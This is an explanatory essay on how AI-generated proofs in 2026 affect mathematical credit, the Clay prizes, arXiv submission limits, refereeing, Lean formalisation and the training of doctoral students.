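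Mathematicians have accepted collective authors before. A group of French mathematicians has published textbooks as Nicolas Bourbaki since the 1930s. In 2009 Gowers invited anyone to help prove a theorem in the comments on his blog, and the participants published the result under the name D.H.J. Polymath. Anyone can still read the comments to see who had which idea. OpenAI has a comparable record in the 2.7 million messages its agents exchanged while solving the problem. If it published them, a corporate name on the title page would matter much less.

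Mathematicians have proposed three kinds of rule for credit. The Leiden Declaration would allow only humans to be authors. Juhász raises the possibility of also giving credit for what an AI contributed. Etingof and Gerovitch want to end the ownership of theorems. The table applies each rule to the Navier–Stokes proof.

| Rule | Who gets credit | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only people can be authors | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for the strategy, and any OpenAI staff who vouch for the proof | Perhaps no person had the ideas that completed it |
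| AI contributions also count | The same people, and the model for the steps it found | The credit for the model serves as advertising for its owner |
| Nobody owns a theorem | Anyone who can explain the proof, such as Lei and Ren | Companies still gain by being first |

Authorship has always combined credit for ideas with responsibility for errors. A model can supply ideas, but it can't answer readers' questions after publication or lose its reputation over a mistake. This is a good reason to reserve authorship for people, but papers should still disclose what the model did. Lei and Ren sensibly sign the paper themselves and attribute the two ideas to OpenAI in the text.

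Abolishing ownership would have done less than its supporters might hope. If nobody's career had depended on priority, Buckmaster and Alpöge could have spent another month on their paper, but OpenAI would still have raced because it wanted to show what its model could do.

Mathematicians could instead reward being first less and record the sources of ideas more carefully. Buckmaster did this when he credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind his programme and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, although other people and machines had finished the programme's most famous theorem. Klainerman warns that if credit goes mainly to whoever completes a proof, people with half-finished ideas have every reason to keep them private. *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (Buckmaster 2026) treats the same concern as a duty to graduate students and postdocs, "to protect their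 ideas and recognize their contributions".

### The Clay prizes

The Clay Mathematics Institute has time to consider these questions, because it cannot give a prize for any of the 2026 results before the autumn of 2028. Its rules require a solution to a Millennium problem to appear in a respected refereed publication or another outlet that its advisers accept. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the proof, before the institute considers an award.

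OpenAI does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, but this may not settle the matter, because the institute takes no direct submissions and chooses whom to consider. It has to decide which question the prize was for. OpenAI proved what the official description asks for, but its proof uses the force, which Scientific American calls an often-ignored piece of the problem. Shaw reports that many experts found this unsatisfying because the force is so finely tuned. The pair's November theorem came second, but it answers the question that most mathematicians cared about, and it should also satisfy statement C, since a force of zero is a smooth force.

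Under the institute's original rules, its advisers had to consider whether a solution depended crucially on insights that others had published earlier, and those people could share the prize. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would have a strong case for a share on that basis. A similar problem arose in 2010, when the institute awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture to Grigori Perelman. He turned it down and said that Richard Hamilton, whose method he had used, deserved as much credit as he did.

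The mathematician who directed the work on the Riemann hypothesis could accept the prize money, but he released his proof as millions of lines of code. Before the institute can consider awarding the prize, somebody has to publish a version that referees can assess, and that person may have a claim to some of the credit.

### Hiring by conversation

Etingof and Gerovitch propose that hiring committees stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability and rely much more on sustained mathematical contact with candidates, through talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and collaborative work.

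These activities reveal different things. A candidate can rehearse a talk, perhaps with a model's help, but audience questions will soon go beyond the script. In an oral examination, a committee can ask a candidate what happens if she drops an assumption from her main theorem. A week of working together would show whether she notices promising questions and whether she gives up too early. Mentoring takes the longest to assess because students' progress takes years to see, and many postdocs have never had a chance to supervise anyone.

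If hiring committees judged mathematicians on how well they understand their problems, young candidates would benefit mainly because being scooped would matter less. If a company proves a candidate's theorem a month before she finishes, she loses priority but can still explain the problem better than anyone else in the room. These criteria would also be fair to people who refuse to use AI, and committees would not need to find out who had used it.

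If 300 people apply for a post, and two examiners each spend an hour preparing for each candidate and an hour talking to them, the process takes 1,200 hours, or about 30 weeks of full-time work. Examining a shortlist of ten takes 40 hours. Most departments would therefore still use papers and letters of recommendation to choose the shortlist, the stage at which the old system does the most harm to somebody who has just lost a problem.

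Departments could share the work. If 100 of them ran one round of examinations for 1,000 candidates, each would contribute 40 hours. France already does something like this for schoolteachers. In the oral part of the *agrégation*, a national competition, several hundred mathematics candidates a year give a lesson and answer a jury's questions. But one bad afternoon could count against a candidate in every department, and people would soon start training for the examination.

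Conversation also favours those who are quick, confident and fluent in the examiners' language. Laurent Schwartz, who won a Fields Medal in 1950, wrote that he had always been slow and had once thought himself stupid because of it. An hour at a blackboard exposes slowness that a written proof would not show. Personnel psychologists have found that interviews predict performance much better when every candidate gets the same questions and the examiners use the same marking scheme. Standardising the examination in this way would also reduce favouritism, but it would be less like the open-ended discussion that Etingof and Gerovitch have in mind. Giving candidates the problem a few days in advance would help slow thinkers, but it would also let candidates consult a model.

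Still, a structured conversation might well be fairer than current hiring, in which committees depend on letters from well-known professors and a student with a famous supervisor starts with a large advantage. The benefit might be greatest for someone from a less prestigious university who has mastered a difficult subject.

Few of these ideas had become rules by early December 2026. Despite the appeals from Harlev and the Harvard summit, no major department seems to have announced new criteria for hiring or promotion. Hiring for jobs starting in autumn 2027 had already begun, so most applicants will have to submit the usual list of papers.

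## Publication and refereeing

A list of papers is useful to a hiring committee because referees have read the papers. In 2026 mathematicians began posting papers much faster than referees can read them. arXiv now limits how many each person may submit, and at least one journal stopped taking new manuscripts for three weeks.

### Twice as many papers in a year

Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, counted the mathematics preprints on arXiv, excluding those also listed under computer science. He found 3,945 for September 2025 and 8,203 for September 2026. From 2022 to late 2025 the number had grown by about 7% a year, a rate that would double it in ten years. Growth sped up in March 2026 and was fastest in late summer. The number of preprints in differential geometry nearly tripled in the year to September, while the number in numerical analysis, where researchers depend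 more on large computations, grew by 60%.

Other subjects were growing too. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 47,127 entries on arXiv's mathematics lists from January to August 2026, up from 35,307 in the same months of 2025. They estimate that the total would have been about 42,100 if mathematics had only kept pace with a comparable mix of other fields, so more than half of the rise was part of a wider surge. Mathematics grew fastest just after their data end.

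It is harder to say how much of this growth is due to AI. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) covers 32,944 mathematics papers posted between 1 March and 20 August. In 3,575 of them, about 11%, the authors disclosed using AI, and in 1,225 they said it had helped construct a proof. These are minimum figures, because many authors who use AI don't mention it. Contaldi instead notes that the growth followed the release in late 2025 of models that can work on long tasks alone, and that subjects that need laboratories or telescopes grew less than mathematics. His own paper is a small piece of evidence. An AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, and he thinks the job would otherwise have taken him at least a week, but a referee who reads the paper with the usual care saves no time.

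Contaldi attributes two-thirds of the growth in mathematics papers to a larger number of authors, and concludes that a few very prolific people are not the main cause. He is right about the prolific people, since only 53 had their names on more than five papers that September. But he counted authors within a single month, and a mathematician who goes from two papers a year to four is roughly twice as likely to appear in any given September. Some of his additional authors may therefore be the same people writing more often. Nee and colleagues followed authors over eight months, and their figures imply that the number of active authors rose by only about 17%.

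### Half the time for each paper

Journals rarely publish monthly submission figures, so this example uses invented numbers to show the effect on refereeing. If the mathematicians in one field receive 1,000 papers a year and can spare 20,000 hours to referee them, each paper gets 20 hours. If submissions then grow as fast as September's preprints did, the same people receive about 2,080 papers, and each paper gets about 9.6 hours.

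Editors could keep 20 hours for each refereed paper by refereeing fewer papers. If they first spent half an hour on each submission, they would use 1,040 hours and have enough time left to referee about 950 papers. They would reject the other 1,130 after the half-hour reading. An author's reputation probably influences a half-hour reading more than a 20-hour one.

The real burden on referees may be lower, because some preprints never go to a journal and new authors can referee too. It may also be higher if machine-written proofs read too smoothly, as Tao warned, and so take more of a referee's time than papers did before.

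On 19 October *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics* suspended new submissions until 9 November. In a notice for the publisher, EDP Sciences, Sargsyan attributes the pause to a substantial increase in manuscripts across the field, driven largely by AI. The pause was part of a joint initiative with five other probability and statistics journals, including *Bernoulli* and the *Electronic Journal of Probability*. Authors could still send revisions, and the editors planned to use the three weeks to reconsider the journal's scope and its guidance on AI.

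Some reviewers already have a model write their reviews. Contaldi cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews sent to a major machine-learning conference in late 2025. An editor who wanted a model's opinion could get one without a referee.

### The rules now in force

arXiv has changed its rules four times in a year.

- **31 October 2025:** The computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them. Moderators were receiving many that were little more than annotated bibliographies, according to The Decoder. This rule does not cover mathematics.
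- **21 January 2026:** First-time submitters need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. An email address from a university used to be enough, as Library Learning Space (2026) explains.
- **May 2026:** Authors risk a one-year ban if a paper contains unchecked AI output. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples in CERN Courier (2026) include references to papers that do not exist and a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers.
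- **1 October 2026:** Nobody may submit more than two papers in a calendar month or have more than three under consideration at once. The limit covers all subjects together and includes rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits, as theHigherGeometer noted.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The ban also catches only careless authors, because one who deletes the stray comment and checks the references can still submit a wrong proof.

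The monthly limit is temporary. Boboris (2026) says in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv needs time to improve its moderation and work out what good practice with AI looks like. In September, arXiv received 40,363 submissions across all subjects, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

The large publishers mainly regulate authorship and disclosure. Springer Nature, which publishes *Inventiones Mathematicae*, announced in January 2023 that it would not accept a language model as an author and that authors should document their use of one. Elsevier, which publishes *Advances in Mathematics*, asks authors to include a separate declaration on generative AI in the manuscript. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the Leiden Declaration, which calls for peer-reviewed publication, but the endorsement does not bind authors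 or journals.

### Five proposals and what they would break

In a disclosure section, authors state which AI tools they used and for what. This takes only a few lines, but evidence from other subjects suggests that authors do it mainly when asked. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports statements in 7.0% of a sample of Elsevier's 2025 articles, 1.4% of Wiley's and none of the American Chemical Society's. Mandatory statements can also become a formality. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, disclosed AI use, but 95 submissions used an identical statement.

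In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), Alice Barbora Tumpach proposes that authors also disclose their resources. In her own disclosure, she explains that her permanent post is outside the country where her family lives, so she holds a temporary position on a competitive scholarship and has no professional AI account. This information could be very useful to a committee comparing her with someone who has unlimited access to the best models, but many people would not want to publish their family circumstances with every paper. Disclosure of either kind would disrupt very little, and it does nothing to reduce the number of papers.

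**Limits on papers per author.** arXiv's monthly limit allows one person 24 papers a year, so it doesn't affect a mathematician who doubles her output from two to four. Contaldi calculates that it could have affected at most 23.5% of September's mathematics papers, those with an author who had at least three that month. The limit also applies to submitters rather than authors, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). There might have been even more without the limit, but it did not reverse the trend.

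Tasmin's annual limit on each person's publications could be much stricter. If it counted authors, co-authors could not avoid it by taking turns to submit, but every joint paper would use up part of each co-author's allowance. That would discourage collaboration, which may already be declining: the share of mathematics preprints with a single author rose from 29% to 37% in the year to September. A supervisor might also hesitate to write a paper with a student.

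Avasthi (2026) objects to limiting submissions, arguing that arXiv has made the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time its volunteers have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. Her objection is much stronger for an archive, which nobody has to read from end to end, than for a journal, which needs two or three people to read each paper closely. One journal, the American Journal of Political Science, announced a cap on 4 November (*New AJPS Submission Cap Policy*, 2026).

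The Leiden group suggests that machine proofs come with human descriptions. If journals adopted this, a referee could start from a few pages in which the author explains the proof. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) shows what honest compliance involves. A model produced proofs of five new results about Banach spaces, which are mostly infinite-dimensional spaces with a notion of length. Acuaviva and Acuaviva checked each proof, confirmed that the theorems it cited applied, compared the result with the original question and rewrote the argument. One proof is about 50 pages long.

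The rule would keep out correct proofs that nobody can describe yet, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the day Alpöge released it. A model could write the description too, so editors would have to question authors directly. Authors who expected to be questioned would probably submit fewer papers.

If arXiv required mathematics research papers to pass outside review before submission, as it does for computer science surveys, mathematicians could no longer share a result or establish priority before a referee had read it, which would defeat the purpose of a preprint. The extra work would also fall on journals, which are already short of time. Endorsement is a much lighter requirement that takes an established author a few minutes, but it is harder to get for someone who works alone or far from a research university.

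One option is a separate public archive where anyone could post output marked as unverified, then move it to arXiv or a journal once a person had vouched for it. Acuaviva and Acuaviva already keep their model's original output on a project website, apart from the finished paper. OpenAI put its October manuscripts in a public GitHub repository, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company removed three faulty ones in less than 24 hours. Journals often take months or years to retract a paper.

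Counting a proof in the repository as the first proof would give people a reason to fill it with everything a model produces, but not counting it would let somebody else tidy up the proof and publish it as their own. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, worries about businesses that sell scientists authorship of research papers. He imagines one that trains a program to pick out important questions and has AI try thousands of them. The papers it sold would contain true theorems, so a check for fake results would not expose them. A large archive of unclaimed proofs would save such a business the cost of running the models.

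Of the five, the labelled repository would probably help most, because it gives people somewhere other than arXiv to put machine output. To work, it would need a rule that credits whoever verifies and explains a proof and requires the machine source to be named.

### What formal proof can take over

Formal proof can relieve referees of the slowest part of their work. If a Lean file compiles and its final statement is the right one, nobody has to check the steps. Suppose that in the invented field above, a referee spends 15 of the 20 hours on correctness, and Lean removes all 15. Referees could then give all 2,080 papers proper attention within the same 20,000 hours if about 69% came with formal proofs. OpenAI produced complete Lean proofs for 42% of its October results. Most mathematicians have supplied none, though Gowers's experience of translating a paper without knowing Lean suggests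 that this could change quickly.

The referee spends the remaining five hours on questions that a proof checker cannot answer, such as whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. The two did not match for dozens of OpenAI's October results. Mathlib may not contain the definitions needed in specialised fields, so the author has to write them and the referee has even more to read.

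Referees also judge whether a result matters. Klainerman illustrates this with two treatments of the same problem. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Évariste Galois then explained which equations have such solutions by studying the symmetries of their roots, and his ideas changed algebra. Klainerman says that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof. The proof checker Lean would accept both arguments, but only a reader who knows algebra could judge which one to build on.

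A Lean file lists the formal results it uses, but it doesn't show that a proof strategy came from an article unless the author adds a comment. Referees therefore still have to look for missing sources.

### Repairing the literature

Referees normally trust the published theorems an author cites, so an old error can pass into a new paper even when everyone does their job properly. Specialists may know that some published theorems are false, as Thurston's colleagues did, but that knowledge would not reach newcomers or a model trained on the papers. A proof can also be too long for one referee to check. In Klainerman's subject, the complete proof that certain black holes are stable fills well over 2,000 pages across many technical papers.

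Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematicians to use AI for a "big cleanup" that would find and fix errors, gaps, obscure arguments and clashing conventions, and connect results that people have discovered more than once under different names. They also want proofs formalised and verified in Lean, with a readable account alongside the code. Avigad lists other uses for a formal library, including searching for results and teaching, so the work would be useful even where the old proofs turn out to be sound.

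Checking suspected errors also slows the cleanup, because a model can list a thousand in an afternoon and somebody has to decide which are real. Formalisation helps because a person or program trying to formalise a faulty proof gets stuck at a particular step, which an expert can check first. But getting stuck doesn't prove that the step is wrong, and the experts who check it are the same people who referee new papers. The best place to start might be the theorems that new papers cite most, since many other results depend on them.

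They also expect the paper to change. Recorded talks, AI-written texts and interactive companions would join the traditional article, and some papers would become virtual agents that answer readers' questions about the work. This could save a reader days of puzzling over a compressed argument. They would do well to keep one advantage of a fixed text, that every reader sees the same words and can point to the line that is wrong. An agent might explain a gap differently each time somebody asks.

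### Careers without refereed papers

Mordecki, of the University of the Republic in Uruguay, wrote in November that building a career on peer-reviewed articles no longer seems feasible, and cited the suspension at *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics* as a sign of the strain. He also thinks it is unrealistic to ask referees to assess AI-written papers without using AI, as some editorial boards recommend. He expects preprints to matter more, and advises authors to write them in careful human language and post them in more than one archive. He leaves open how committees should judge ability without a list of publications.

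His conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence. In the invented field, journals could still referee about 950 papers a year properly, nearly as many as before, but they could not referee most of what people write. Refereed publications would then be harder to get, and a young mathematician could easily finish a doctorate with good work but no accepted papers. Contaldi warns evaluators that publication counts from before and after late 2025 are no longer comparable in the affected fields.

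Papers now both explain mathematics and measure progress. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, would have people write them mainly to help each other understand mathematics, and would use a "Mathematical Universal Machine" to measure progress. This would take a lot of pressure off referees, because an unrefereed explanation can still be useful. But it would move the hard judgement of which results count as progress from people who can explain their reasons to a machine that somebody has to design. Mordecki's preprints avoid that problem, but they are weak evidence about a candidate, since a model can write one in an afternoon.

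## Training new mathematicians

A doctoral thesis now has the same weakness as a preprint, because an AI model could have written much of it. Supervisors also have a harder job than hiring committees, because they have to train mathematicians as well as recognise them, and that training has usually begun with work that a model can now do in an afternoon.

### The first problem

For a typical first problem, the supervisor picked a known theorem about one kind of object and asked whether it also held for a slightly broader kind. The student read the proof line by line until she found where it used the restriction, then tried to do without it, getting stuck several times. After some months she had a modest new theorem or could explain exactly why there wasn't one. These problems suited beginners because the known proof gave them a place to start.

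Models do this kind of work well and cheaply. Tasmin's own project was fairly similar, and she thought it would take another mathematician months or cost about $200 to do with a model.

A student's first research problem used to provide both a skill and a paper. When AI can solve the problem, the student loses only the paper, because extending a proof by hand teaches as much as ever, even if a model extended the same proof last week. But it is hard to spend four months on a question that a chatbot can answer, and harder still if a fellow student publishes three papers in that time.

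Written homework has also lost much of its value as evidence, because a lecturer who reads a polished solution can't tell whether the student found it. Thomas Koberda writes in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that getting a sophisticated argument out of a model may take little expertise, but finding the flaw in it may take years of training. Beginners are therefore the least able to check a model's output.

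Koberda reports that Jacob Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students for now because he worried that a conventional project begun today could prepare them for a career that may no longer exist in recognisable form.

### Examining judgment

David Glickenstein of the University of Arizona makes the most practical proposal. In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026), he wants programmes to say openly that they teach and examine mathematical judgment, the ability to decide whether a definition, proof, example or computation is sound and useful. Lecturers have always looked for this, but they usually call it "mathematical maturity" and rarely explain what they mean.

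Glickenstein separates course content from habits that carry over between subjects, such as stating things precisely, checking proofs and noticing when one has stopped understanding. He cites a study by Shepherd and van de Sande that compared how first-year undergraduates, graduate students and professors read unfamiliar mathematics. The professors more often read symbols for their meaning, persevered through confusing passages and made up examples as they read. Glickenstein thinks greater knowledge explains only part of the difference, so programmes can teach these habits directly.

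He would keep every existing kind of assessment and change what it asks.

In courses, students who prove a theorem would also identify where the proof uses each hypothesis and find a counterexample when one is removed. In another assignment, they would ask a model for a proof, mark the unsupported steps and replace them with valid ones. Glickenstein borrows a scheme from the mathematician J. M. Hyman in which students are told for each assignment whether AI is forbidden, a tutor, a collaborator or the object of study.

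Qualifying exams, which American doctoral students usually have to pass before starting a thesis, would normally remain free of AI. Glickenstein suggests using 20 to 30 percent of the exam to test judgment. In one of his sample questions, candidates assess a student's claim that if a sequence of functions converges at every point and the integrals also converge, then the functions converge uniformly, meaning that they get close to their limit everywhere at once.

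The functions $x, x^2, x^3, \dots$ on the interval from 0 to 1 show that the statement is false. At every point below 1 the powers shrink to 0, and at 1 they stay at 1. The area under $x^n$ is $\tfrac{1}{n+1}$, which shrinks to 0, the area under the limit. But however large $n$ is, there are points just to the left of 1 where $x^n$ is still above one half, so the convergence is not uniform. Glickenstein also asks for a similar statement that is true. One answer is Dini's theorem, which guarantees uniform convergence on a closed interval if continuous functions decrease at every point to a continuous limit. Here the limit jumps at 1, so the theorem doesn't apply.

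In oral exams, examiners would ask why a definition is the right one, which lemma is central to a proof, and what the student would try if her approach failed. They could also give her a plausible but incorrect proof and ask what is wrong with it.

The dissertation committee would decide early which uses of AI to allow, treating them differently according to risk. Correcting grammar is low-risk, while generating a proof or an interpretation may change the mathematics. The thesis would include a statement disclosing the use of AI, and the student would have to be able to defend every claim independently.

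Glickenstein borrows a distinction from Corbin, Dawson and Liu, who study assessment. Some changes only tell students what they may do, and work only if students obey. Others alter the assessment itself so that it produces good evidence whether or not students obey. Most universities' AI policies rely on obedience, but the thesis defence already produces good evidence without it, because the student has to answer the questions herself.

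Judgment tasks set as homework also depend on students following the rules on AI use. Models are good at finding errors, as readers of Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed, so asking a student to find the flaw in a proof tests her only if she answers in an exam room. But such exam questions would cost a department almost nothing, and it could start using them next term.

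### What a thesis should show

Glickenstein leaves the purpose of the thesis roughly as it was, but Koberda argues that it has to change. Koberda starts from why a society needs human experts. Airlines still employ trained pilots, although an autopilot can do much of the flying, because somebody has to supervise the system and step in when necessary. People who could get correct answers from a machine but could not question them would give up part of their ability to govern themselves. Koberda concludes that universities have to keep training experts, even if machines become better than people at everything the experts do.

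Koberda wants a doctorate to certify intellectual agency, which Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring committees to look for. He defines it as "mathematical judgment exercised from within mathematics", not the ability to manage people or machines. He argues that this judgment requires technical skill, because an unskilled person has nothing to compare a machine's answer with.

He suggests that a thesis contain four things:

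1. a substantial mathematical contribution
2. an account of how the problem arose, where the ideas came from and which approaches failed
3. an explanation of where the result fits and what other mathematicians should learn from it
4. a description of which tasks the student gave to machines, how she checked the output and where her own judgment came in

The defence would then count for more than it often does now. Examiners might change a hypothesis and ask the student which steps of the proof fail, or ask her to rebuild part of an argument or compare two approaches. Koberda warns that personality, language, disability and nerves affect how people perform in oral exams, so he would treat the defence as one piece of evidence among several and offer other supervised formats.

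Koberda expects a thesis to contain original results, at least ordinarily. Etingof and Gerovitch say that it need not contain the first proof of anything, because its originality can lie in ideas, methods, questions, connections or synthesis. The difference matters to a student whose theorem a company proves in her fourth year. Under Koberda's model she would probably still pass, since the rest of the thesis would show what she understood, but she would have to argue that her contribution was still substantial. She would not need to make that argument under Etingof and Gerovitch's rule. Their rule also makes the old kind of first problem possible again, because a student could safely spend months extending a proof by hand.

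The standard could become vague. Examiners can check whether a theorem is new much more easily than whether a synthesis is original, and a model can write a synthesis. They would have to rely mostly on the defence, where they rarely fail anyone.

### Working alone and working with AI

Koberda's advice for the years before the thesis depends on distinguishing productive from premature cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a tool). Offloading is productive when it removes drudgery without weakening the person's competence, and premature when the person would have built that competence by doing the task. A professor who asks a model for a counterexample in a neighbouring field may lose nothing, but a first-year student who does the same may never learn to find counterexamples.

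He proposes that students alternate between an independent mode, without AI, and an augmented mode in which supervisors encourage careful and "perhaps even aggressive" use of it. To find out whether a student can do something herself, a programme has to take away the tools that would do it for her. He attaches no moral weight to working without AI. He says it isn't yet clear whether AI offers a shortcut to expertise, and that finding the right balance will take evidence and many years of experience.

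Etingof and Gerovitch want students to keep solving problems, and recommend learning by discovery, as in V. B. Alekseev's *Abel's Theorem in Problems and Solutions*. Its readers work through a long series of problems until they have proved for themselves Abel's result about equations of degree five. AI would help by giving hints instead of solutions, clarifying examples, and setting problems that reveal what a student has missed. They would add oral examinations to supervised written tests, and they don't want universities to attempt a perfect technological defence against cheating. Etingof's earlier guide for beginners, *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026), states a principle: "We should make the most of AI in order to know more mathematics."

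Tao is stricter than Etingof and thinks AI should be tightly restricted in training. They disagree more about whether students can be trusted with AI during training than about what students need to learn. A student who asks AI for a hint can just as easily ask for the solution, and she will be most tempted when she is stuck, which is also when she has the most to learn. This is a good reason for tight limits in the first years but a weaker one later, because a student who finished her doctorate without seriously using AI would have to learn to check its output while starting to look for a job.

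In *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the future of mathematics departments, Koberda and Alex Kontorovich suggest that students return to an argument an AI explained a few days earlier and try to rebuild it without help. A student who can't has only recognised the argument. Koberda and Kontorovich also say that students need chances to make mistakes without feeling that every conversation is an examination, a concern relevant to the many proposals for oral exams.

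### A week in an AI research lab

Etingof and Gerovitch combine the two ways of working in what they call an AI research lab, a small group of students with a shared background, led by a faculty member. Both help run PRIMES, MIT's research programme for school students, and they think the model could work at any level from high school to graduate study.

They describe a cycle of steps without fixing a timetable. Suppose that six graduate students have read Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample, which multiplies a line by a quadratic and forgets which factor was which. They want to know what happens with a line and a cubic. Their week might run like this:

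- **Monday:** The group meets at a blackboard without a computer. Somebody points out that the product has degree four and therefore usually four roots, any of which could have come from the line, so the map should send four pairs to the same product. The students write down this guess and several others.
- **Tuesday:** The faculty lead gives the notes to an AI and asks it to respond to them. The students receive its reply and divide it up.
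- **Wednesday and Thursday:** One student checks the condition that Tao used to remove ambiguity, which sets the resultant equal to 1. She notices that changing the sign of both factors alters neither their product nor, in this case, the resultant. Every factorisation therefore appears twice, and the map is eight-to-one. Another student looks for coordinates on the space of pairs, and a third reads the papers that the AI cited. They then meet to discuss what they found.
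- **Friday:** The group writes up what survived in a shared document, where students, the lead and the AI can all comment. The open questions go on the blackboard the following Monday.

The order is the best part of the design because the students commit to guesses before any machine replies. Since the lead writes the prompt, nobody can quietly skip the thinking. The student who found the sign problem also learned why the resultant condition works for quadratics but not for cubics, which she might easily have missed in a finished proof.

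When students divide up the reply, however, each checks only part of it and may take the rest on trust. Rotating the parts would help. Etingof and Gerovitch would judge a lab by the mathematics it produces and by how much its members grow, but only the mathematics is easy to report to a dean. The lab also takes several hours of a professor's week and serves only a handful of students.

### What experiments have found

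The best-known experiment on offloading in mathematics took place at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes totalling nearly 1,000 pupils to three ways of practising. Some pupils had only their books and notes, others had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and the rest had a version that used teachers' advice to give hints without revealing the answer. Everyone then sat a test without help.

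| Practice with | Score in practice, compared with notes only | Score in the later test, compared with notes only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot didn't realise that they had learned less. The hints removed the harm, but pupils who had them gained nothing measurable in the test, despite doing more than twice as well in practice. This is a strong argument against lecturers judging students by work they did with a model.

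A well-designed AI tutor can help students learn. At Harvard, Greg Kestin and colleagues gave 194 physics students one lesson in an interactive class and another at home with an AI tutor. The tutor guided them through problems step by step without giving them whole solutions. Their median learning gain was more than twice as large with the tutor as in the class, and they spent less time.

Formal proofs are a kind of program, so research on programmers may be relevant too. In a trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz immediately afterwards, while those without one averaged 67%. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code.

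Evidence on proof writing is much thinner. Yoon, Lee, Lee and Kwon, whom Koberda cites, distinguish students who first try to prove a statement alone from students who work with an AI from the start, the comparison doctoral programmes most need. Beginners may be at risk because AI models are excellent at the surface features of an argument. In an older study by Annie and John Selden, which Glickenstein cites, the eight undergraduates interviewed focused on those features and were poor at telling whether the argument proved the theorem.

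In the Turkish and Anthropic trials, people did better in the later test when AI had given them hints or explanations than when it had done the work for them. This fits Hyman's distinction between AI as a tutor and AI as a collaborator. But the pupils in Turkey had minutes or hours to learn something their teachers already understood. A doctoral student has to learn how to work for years on something nobody understands, and no trial seems to have tested how AI affects that.

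### Advice for students

Universities will not settle any of this before current students graduate. In *Navigating the AI Crisis* (2026), Tarik Aougab of Haverford College writes directly to them because he is frustrated that senior colleagues who calmly imagine the end of professional mathematics hardly mention young people. He doesn't tell students whether to use AI.

Aougab first advises students to keep learning in the old way while watching what changes. Some students have told him that their advisers want them to stop reading and practising mathematics this way and adapt completely to AI. He thinks this is as misguided as it would have been to stop teaching integration when the program Mathematica came out. In his view, advisers know a lot of mathematics but no more than their students about how to learn it now. He also suggests that students find out which calculations experts in their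 field expect a machine to do, because colleagues will probably stop valuing that work.

He then tells students to practise explaining things by running seminars without judgment, writing up original lecture notes and talking to each other constantly. He blames mathematicians for part of the chatbots' appeal, because MathOverflow, a website for research questions, has such an intimidating reputation that many young people would sooner ask ChatGPT. His claim that AI can't surpass people at "human beings talking to one another" is true by definition, but it doesn't show that anybody will pay for it. Explaining is also good practice for the oral exams and defences that Glickenstein and Koberda have in mind, so students lose little by following his advice either way.

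Aougab's other advice is political. He wants students to tell each other what they earn, learn how their university spends its money, and form unions with students from other departments. Mathematicians long believed their subject's usefulness protected them from the cuts that hit history and languages, and he thinks they should learn from colleagues who have had to defend their subjects for decades. He also asks students to find out how data centres affect people living nearby, and to think carefully about which AI systems to use, if any. He would prefer small, open models that mathematicians build themselves.

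### What departments have changed

Universities have mostly written rules. Glickenstein surveyed policies that apply to graduate students, and some of the clearest are these.

| Institution | Rule on AI |
| --- | --- |
| Notre Dame, mathematics | Bans AI-generated content in comprehensive exams and theses, with approved and disclosed exceptions |
| Oxford, Mathematical Institute | Lets master's students use it for literature searches, grammar and help with code, but not to write substantial text or interpret the mathematics |
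| Northwestern, mathematics | Accepts it as an aid to understanding, but students must write homework in their own words |
| Georgia, graduate school | Forbids it in theses unless the student's committee has approved a particular use |
| Illinois State, graduate school | Requires students to tell their committee about every use |

Several of these rules were written before the results of 2026. Georgia's dates from 2024, when the main worry was that a chatbot would write the text of a thesis. All the rules depend on students' honesty, and no department seems to have announced the exam changes Glickenstein proposes.

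Individual supervisors and groups have moved faster. Rivera's *Statement on AI usage for PhD students* (2026) requires his doctoral students at Purdue to say whether and how they use AI in their studies and research. He argues that they build mathematical maturity by enduring confusion and pursuing dead ends, and that every shortcut deprives them of something essential. Proofs and Prompts, a collective of symplectic geometers (who study a kind of geometry that grew out of mechanics), says its *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026) might "soon be obsolete". The collective insists that mathematicians must remain the only judges of whether a result is interesting.

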